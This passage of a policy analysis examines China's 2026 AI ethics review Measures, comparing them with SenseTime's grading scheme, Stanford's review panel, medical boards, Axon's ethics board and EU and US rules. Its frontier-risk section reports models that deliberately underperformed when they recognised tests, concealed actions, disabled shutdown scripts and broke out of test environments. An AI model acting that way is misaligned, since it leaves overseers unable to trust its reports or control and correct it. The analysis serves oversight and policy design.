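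Several Chinese authors describe reviews as a formality. According to 周, 孙 and 周, committees facing grant deadlines often stamped applications they had no time to examine, and some projects received no real review after funding either. 赵 makes a similar complaint. In April 2025, the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under MIIT, listed perfunctory ethics review among the reasons people might lose control of AI. None of them gives a rate, so the problem could affect a small share of reviews or most of them.

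### What SenseTime discloses

SenseTime, a Chinese company that makes image-recognition software and large AI models, has published an unusually detailed account of its ethics reviews. Its brochure *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (2025) describes a committee set up in 2020, chaired by a company vice president, with internal and external members. SenseTime's sustainability report, *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), explains how the company grades products.

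| Grade | Type of product | Review |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No machine learning or AI functions | None |
| E1 | No obvious effect on safety, personal rights, fair markets or the environment | Mainly self-checks |
| E2 | Indirect or potentially important effects on these | Special assessment |
| E3 | Direct effects on these | Strict review throughout |
| E4 | Violates the law or the company's ethical principles | Forbidden |

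A product team opens a case on an internal platform and fills in a checklist, and the ethics team then grades the product. A team with an E4 product must redesign or abandon it. The ethics team reviews all other products before launch, and one that fails cannot go on sale until the product team has fixed the problem and passed a new review. After launch, the ethics team keeps checking all E3 products and some E2 products, and may survey their users.

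This goes further than the Measures in covering the release of finished products. The brochure also provides for withdrawing products already on sale, but it leaves that decision to "the company", so it is unclear whether the committee could insist on a withdrawal that managers opposed.

The process falls short of the Measures in other respects. It begins when a team proposes a product, possibly long after the underlying research started. Neither document describes a committee vote on an individual product. If an E1 product fell within Article 2, a self-check would not be enough, because even the simplified procedure requires two committee members.

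Neither document reports how many products the ethics team graded E4, sent back or stopped, and neither describes a single case. A few figures on refusals would be much better evidence that the committee changes projects.

The hardest test of such a committee would be a profitable product with serious human-rights risks. In 2019 the US government put SenseTime on an export blacklist, alleging that its technology had been used in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. SenseTime denies the allegation. The brochure's history of the company's ethics work does not mention it, so readers cannot tell from the brochure whether the committee has reviewed sales of surveillance software.

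SenseTime plans to publish reports on its ethics reviews in 2026 and 2027, which could fill some of these gaps. In January 2025, its committee passed a pilot certification of its management that MOST and the market regulator organised.

Alibaba, Ant Group and Baidu have also announced ethics committees, but the announcements do not show what the committees have changed. The China Center for Information Industry Development asked more than ten companies, including Huawei, Tencent and JD.com, how they wanted the governance of AI ethics to improve. They commonly asked for supervision that distinguishes between uses and levels of risk, and for clearer, better coordinated rules. These requests are reasonable, but none would make reviewers more independent.

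### Stanford's review of AI proposals

The clearest evidence that a review can change AI research is several years old and comes from Stanford University. American research boards judge harm to a study's participants, so they can miss harm to everyone else. Stanford therefore created a separate panel, which *ESR* (2021) describes. Researchers had to complete the panel's review before they could receive money from one of the university's major AI grant programmes.

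The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the range of people consulted, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers felt the process had influenced the design of their project, and all the researchers were willing to submit future projects.

More than half of the researchers said the review had influenced them, so it was probably more than a formality. But the people who ran the panel also conducted the study, and the researchers may have wanted to stay on good terms with the panel because it controlled access to grants. "Influenced" could also mean anything from adding a paragraph on risks to changing the experiment. In a stronger test, independent experts would compare the plans from before and after the review, without knowing which was which, and identify the safer one.

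The result may not apply to companies. A professor who needs a grant has a strong reason to cooperate, but a company funds its own work and may lose sales while it waits for the review.

### What medical boards show about consistency

Nobody knows precisely how much harm medical research boards prevent, even though they are much older than AI ethics committees. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains that researchers would need a comparison group that faced the same risks without any review, which would be very difficult or impossible to arrange. Studying one board at a time also underestimates the whole system's effect. For example, a scientist who expects a refusal may drop a dangerous plan before any board sees it.

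The same article argues that obviously unethical studies are now rare, so catching them is only a minimum standard, and that boards mainly add value by improving acceptable studies. A Chinese committee that refuses nothing may therefore still be useful if it often sends plans back for changes. Article 16 of the Measures includes the outcome "review again after revision", so an authority could compare the first and final versions of a plan.

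*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* compared how 14 American hospitals handled the same standard plan for an improvement study. Thirteen conducted their own review and one accepted the coordinating university's approval. All 14 approved the plan without revisions.

The 13 boards reviewed the same plan separately and left it unchanged. If each had had a 20% chance of requiring a change, the chance that none would was only about 5%. The plan may simply have been good, and improvement studies tend to be less risky than drug trials. At least for low-risk projects, though, the result supports Article 18 of the Measures, which lets partners recognise each other's reviews.

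*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes tests of consistency in England, in which several of the country's 67 committees review the same project and researchers compare the minutes. The paper proposes a score that divides the number of main themes by the number of all themes raised. If the committees raised 20 themes and 5 of them were main themes, the score would be 0.25. A low score means that the requests a project receives depend heavily on which committee reviews it.

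Trace and Kolstoe accept that review is complex but do not think this excuses inconsistency. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* is more tolerant and expects some variation, because small groups are judging difficult moral questions. Both positions are reasonable, since two committees may weigh the same risk differently, but it is worrying if one of them does not notice the risk.

China could run the English exercise cheaply by having MIIT send the file on one companion chatbot to ten committees and two service centres and compare their replies. If only three of the twelve asked about users who talk to the chatbot for hours every day, MIIT would know to cover such use in its training courses.

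### Ethics boards inside Western technology companies

Some companies were reviewing their own research with human participants before China's 2026 measures. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists a programme at Microsoft Research that began in 2013 and a committee at Google DeepMind from 2019. The paper recommends that independent reviewers include representatives of the community as well as scientists and people who know research ethics. The Chinese rules require members from outside the organisation, but these could all be professors or lawyers.

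Boards that advise on products have a mixed record. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019, and employees protested against one of its members. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed any projects.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board with more influence. In 2019 the board publicly advised against face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 it voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon nevertheless announced a plan to develop such drones for use against school shooters. Nine members, most of the board, resigned in protest, and the company paused the project. The board affected both products although it had no formal power to stop them.

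Most ethics staff work without such publicity. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight technology companies in the United States. These staff had little authority over products, and made progress by telling product teams that regulation was coming or by presenting ethics as part of product quality. These arguments work less well against harms that are legal and do not make the product worse for paying customers.

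The interviews probably give a one-sided picture, because the researchers found participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations, and did not set out to interview the product managers those participants dealt with. But the finding suggests that the Measures have a real benefit, because an ethics officer in Hangzhou can tell a product team that it must not start without approval, while many of her American counterparts could only try to persuade theirs.

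### What gave some boards influence

These cases suggest that four features help a board change projects. The cases are too few to separate the effects of each feature, and some features occurred together. Stanford's panel, for instance, both controlled access to money and acted early.

| Feature | Evidence from elsewhere | The Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Power over money or release | Stanford withheld grants until the review was complete; Axon could override its board's vote | Work needs approval, but the committee has no express power over sales |
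| Outside members | Axon's could resign publicly without losing their jobs | Required, but with no minimum share |
| Early timing | Stanford's panel reviewed proposals before the university paid out money | Review comes before the work, if the project leader applies |
| Published decisions | Axon's board published its advice on face recognition | Review procedures must be public, but decisions need not be |

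The greatest strength of the Chinese rules is that they give committees the formal power to refuse a project, which neither Axon's board nor most of the American ethics staff had. But a committee must be willing to use this power, and the weak penalties for skipping a review make it easier for managers to bypass the committee.

The rules on timing are also good in principle, but an early review can still be poor if the committee has to approve 30 grant applications on the last day before a deadline. 周, 孙 and 周 also think it is unrealistic to rely on project leaders and institutions to report the riskiest work themselves, since some avoid review, deliberately or not.

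Publication is the weakest point. A committee could publish figures on its decisions and a short description of its main reasons without revealing the trade secrets that Article 3 of the 2023 Ethics Measures protects. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell a careful committee from one that approves everything.

### Should organisations review themselves?

Supporters of self-review can point to what insiders know, for instance that an earlier version of the chatbot kept users awake at night. Review also requires other expertise, and the committees that 夏, 王 and 葛 surveyed outside hospitals had too few members trained in ethics, law or sociology. A committee made up entirely of engineers may understand how the memory function works without asking whether lonely users should have it.

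Self-review can also be faster, because members can meet the same afternoon if a test goes wrong. This helps with software that changes every two weeks, but less so if the review is fast because members don't read the file.

Secrecy is a weaker argument, because companies already show their accounts to outside auditors and their code to security testers under confidentiality agreements. Outside reviewers can read information on site when it is too sensitive to leave the building.

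The main objection to self-review is that reviewers depend on their employer, and a member who votes against the company's most important product may damage her own career. A partial reply from 周, 孙 and 周 is that unethical products can bring delays, higher costs and even bankruptcy, so companies have their own reasons to take ethics seriously. This is convincing when the harm also hurts the company, as with a medical program that gives obviously wrong diagnoses, but not when the harm is profitable. If lonely users pay for longer conversations, for example, the company earns more as they become more dependent, and may never face a lawsuit.

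Sending every project to an outside body would remove much of this conflict but would need far more qualified reviewers than China seems to have. 周, 孙 and 周 suggest regional committees for small research institutes that cannot sustain their own. 赵 would require a committee only where an organisation's research is sensitive, which matches the narrower reading of Article 9. Both ideas make sense given the survey's results, because requiring every AI company to have a committee would probably produce many more committees with three or four members.

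Self-review is therefore defensible for ordinary projects, but only with outside checks on how committees decide. Provincial departments could draw 5% of approved projects at random and have experts from elsewhere read the files. If a committee had approved 20 bad projects, the experts would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. The committee would not know in advance which files they would read, so it would have a reason to review every project carefully.

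## How far the review covers dangers from the most capable models

Random checks of committee files can only catch problems that reviewers know to look for. AI safety researchers worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. These models might deceive their testers, escape human control, or help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Measures do not mention any of these dangers. A committee can ask about all of them, but little in the text prompts it to do so.

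### What the articles cover

Article 2 is broad enough to cover dangers from the most capable models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may threaten life and health, and one that could break into a power company's network may threaten public order, so developing either requires review.

It is difficult to find out what a model can do. Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations, in which testers safely have a model attempt part of a harmful task, such as breaking into a mock company network. The measures don't require these evaluations. Article 12 requires applicants to describe their testing methods but lets them choose the tests, so a company could measure only how well its model writes and calculates.

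The committee may also lack the right experts, because Article 10 does not require any member to know biology or computer security. A committee without expertise in biology could not tell whether a model's answer about a virus is dangerous or standard textbook material. It can invite an adviser, but only if someone recognizes that it needs one.

Deception by a model is even harder for the review to catch, because the question on transparency concerns what the developer discloses, not whether the model misleads the developer. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a Chinese guide to AI risks, cites industry reports of models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. For example, if a model that can recognise tests gives dangerous help in 1 of 200 test conversations, it could do so in 1 of 10 real ones, and the committee's file would not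 show the difference. The committee could ask the team to repeat the test with requests disguised as ordinary work and compare the results.

The controllability question comes closest to addressing loss of control, since it covers robustness, intervention by users and monitoring. But it suits a finished product better than a model in training, which has no users yet and which only the developer's engineers could stop. Robustness also concerns outside disturbances, whereas loss of control involves the model's own behaviour. TC260 describes models that were ordered to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. A careful committee would ask the team to stop the model mid-task, using a switch on a machine that the model cannot reach.

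A model can also develop abilities during training that nobody predicted when the committee approved the plan. The project leader must report changes in risk but may not know of them without testing, and the next follow-up review could be a year away. The company could write tests into its plan, for example after each quarter of the training run, with a rule for when to pause. Skipping the tests would then depart from the approved plan, which violates the 2023 Ethics Measures.

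An outside panel may not review such a model either, because the re-examination list has no entry specifically for frontier models. A model that only answers biology questions, even expertly, probably fits none of the list's three entries.

### The removal of "misuse and abuse"

One change from the draft weakened the review's coverage of these dangers. In CSET's translation of the August 2025 draft, applicants had to assess the risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology. The final Chinese text, in the Institute of Physics reprint, mentions only *yuqi yingyong*, "expected application".

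The expected application of a dangerous model is usually harmless. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and presented it as a tool for defenders. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. An attacker with the same model could exploit such flaws instead of repairing them. A risk assessment limited to the expected application could leave out this use.

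As a hypothetical example, if 5 million people used such a model and one in 100,000 wanted to attack somebody, there would be 50 would-be attackers. A description of the model's expected use would be accurate for everyone else but miss the main danger.

The removal matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and alter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. TC260 warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Developers therefore have to consider misuse before they publish a model.

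MIIT's explanation gives no reason for the change. Concordia AI describes the final text as largely in line with the draft and does not list this change among the differences. One guess is that the drafters thought no applicant can foresee every abuse; another is that they saw misuse as a matter for the internet regulator and the police. The change is odd in either case, because deepfakes are one of the two examples of growing ethical risks in MIIT's explanation, and harmful deepfakes are often made by misusing software with innocent purposes.

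It also runs against the direction of other Chinese policy. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in the previous version of TC260's framework. In September 2026 President Xi Jinping called in Washington for preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

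The practical effect may be modest. A committee can still ask for an assessment of misuse, since Article 12 lets it request more than the listed documents. The article also requires plans to control risks that may arise, and does not limit these to risks from the expected application. The final text adds monitoring, early warning and emergency plans, which the draft did not require in the application. A company that monitors how people use its model may notice attacks it did not predict. But it can do this only while the model runs on its own servers, so a committee reviewing a powerful open-weight model should keep asking the question from the draft.

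### Why the review could still matter

The best argument for the review is that it begins before development. Rules that apply at release don't prevent harm that a model causes during testing. TC260 reports that models have broken out of isolated test environments and into outside systems to improve their scores. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions that escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August. Before the first test, a committee under the Measures could ask how a team will isolate its model, and it could suspend the project if the model got out.

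The government can also strengthen the review without a new law, because MIIT and MOST can change the re-examination list. They could add general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or models that score above a set level on tests of cyberattack skills. Each project would then need re-examination by an outside panel and an entry on MOST's platform, so the authorities would learn which organisations were developing frontier models and what their plans were.

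Adding an entry to the list would not be enough by itself. On the looser reading of Article 26, the developers of many such models could skip the panel. The panel's five experts would also need results from a laboratory able to test the model, since they cannot discover its abilities from an application file. The ministries have shown no hurry to change the list. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker argues that AI safety has risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but that the government has not decided what it thinks about it.

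Technical standards may change the review sooner. Concordia AI reports that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan standards for ethics risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills. The standards could include instructions for committees to ask about misuse and request capability tests.

Judging by CAICT's earlier work, a standard from the institute is more likely to cover cyberattacks than a model that resists shutdown. Its tests of coding models found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The July and August incidents are a good reason to revisit that ranking.

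### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Ethics committees would not need to cover these dangers if other Chinese rules did. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts already consider the country's system of agencies and rules fairly comprehensive. The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most relevant document for frontier risks. TC260 wrote version 3.0 with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the internet regulator, and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

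The framework has become more specific each year. The Straits Times reports that the 2024 version could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. Version 3.0 describes behaviour that testers have already seen, including resistance to shutdown and deception of evaluators. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may fail to predict or control the results.

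TC260 distinguishes cyberattacks by people using AI from those that agents start on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. The second kind is hard to anticipate in any review based on expected use, because neither the developer nor the user intends an attack.

The framework calls for grading risks by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, but the Measures do not grade risks this way. It has separate safety guidelines for developing, deploying, operating and using AI, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also calls for research towards shared rules on catastrophic risks, so it does not treat those rules as settled.

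The framework is non-binding guidance, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). An ethics committee could also use it as a yardstick by asking the applicant to go through the framework's list of risks, including the ones the applicant considers irrelevant, but the Measures do not require committees to do so.

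The internet regulator and other bodies also issued guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. The Straits Times reports that these require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but do not require them to.

Binding law adds little on this subject. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that even the amended Cybersecurity Law does not directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks. The first national standards on AI security, from 2025, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Other instruments therefore cover the gap only partly, because Chinese officials and experts have described the dangers in detail but mostly in documents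 that developers are not required to follow.

That may change, because TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260's priorities for the year include standards on agents and safety guardrails.

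### What Chinese developers have promised

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that 17 Chinese companies endorsed AI Safety Commitments that an industry alliance drew up in December 2024. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. These promises are useful, but none specifies a model capability that would block its release.

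Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had gone further in May 2024 by signing the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promise to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below that level. An ethics committee could ask a signatory for its thresholds and test results. The commitments are voluntary, but a false answer in an ethics application would violate the 2023 Ethics Measures.

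Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written their own voluntary framework. Developers that adopt it must test for extreme-risk capabilities before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*.

The release of GLM-5.3 is the best sign so far that such ideas affect what companies do. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights and limited the most sensitive functions to vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted by eWeek, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. But a delay only gives defenders a head start, because once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the safeguards.

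In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced results from the organisation's monitoring of frontier models. The headline was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. If voluntary work is advancing mainly on misuse, a compulsory question about loss of control would add more than one about misuse, although the Measures would benefit from both.

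### When foreign rules apply

The EU's AI Act and the 2026 American framework deal with frontier models more directly than the Measures do, but they leave out some research that the Measures cover.

| Rules | When they apply | Compulsory? | Treatment of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | Before and during development | Yes | No separate category |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From sale or use, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Depends on the use, not the model's abilities |
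| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Throughout the life of a model intended for the market | Yes | Threshold based on computing power |
| US framework of June 2026 | Up to 30 days before release | No | Government access, with a focus on cybersecurity |

The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research, and generally does not cover development work before a product reaches the market. Under the Chinese measures, a Shanghai university that builds a powerful agent only to study it would need an ethics review if the agent may pose risks. The same project in Paris would fall outside the AI Act, though other research rules might apply.

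The EU has also postponed its duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the hiring model with the ratio of 0.70 falls within the Measures, it already needs a review in China, more than a year before the EU's requirements for such software begin.

The EU's rules cover dangers from the most capable models better than the Measures do. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on that code, is for developers trying to prevent catastrophic risks from development and deployment. A Chinese company could attach a similar document to its ethics application,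 which would give its committee far more to examine than the Measures require.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to design a framework under which developers give the government early access to their models. GCSP describes it as voluntary and centred on cybersecurity, and notes that it rejects mandatory licensing. Government testers can try out a finished model, which a Chinese committee reading a plan cannot do. But a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally has no release date from which to count the 30 days. In China, the same company would need approval before starting, provided its project leader recognised the risk and applied.
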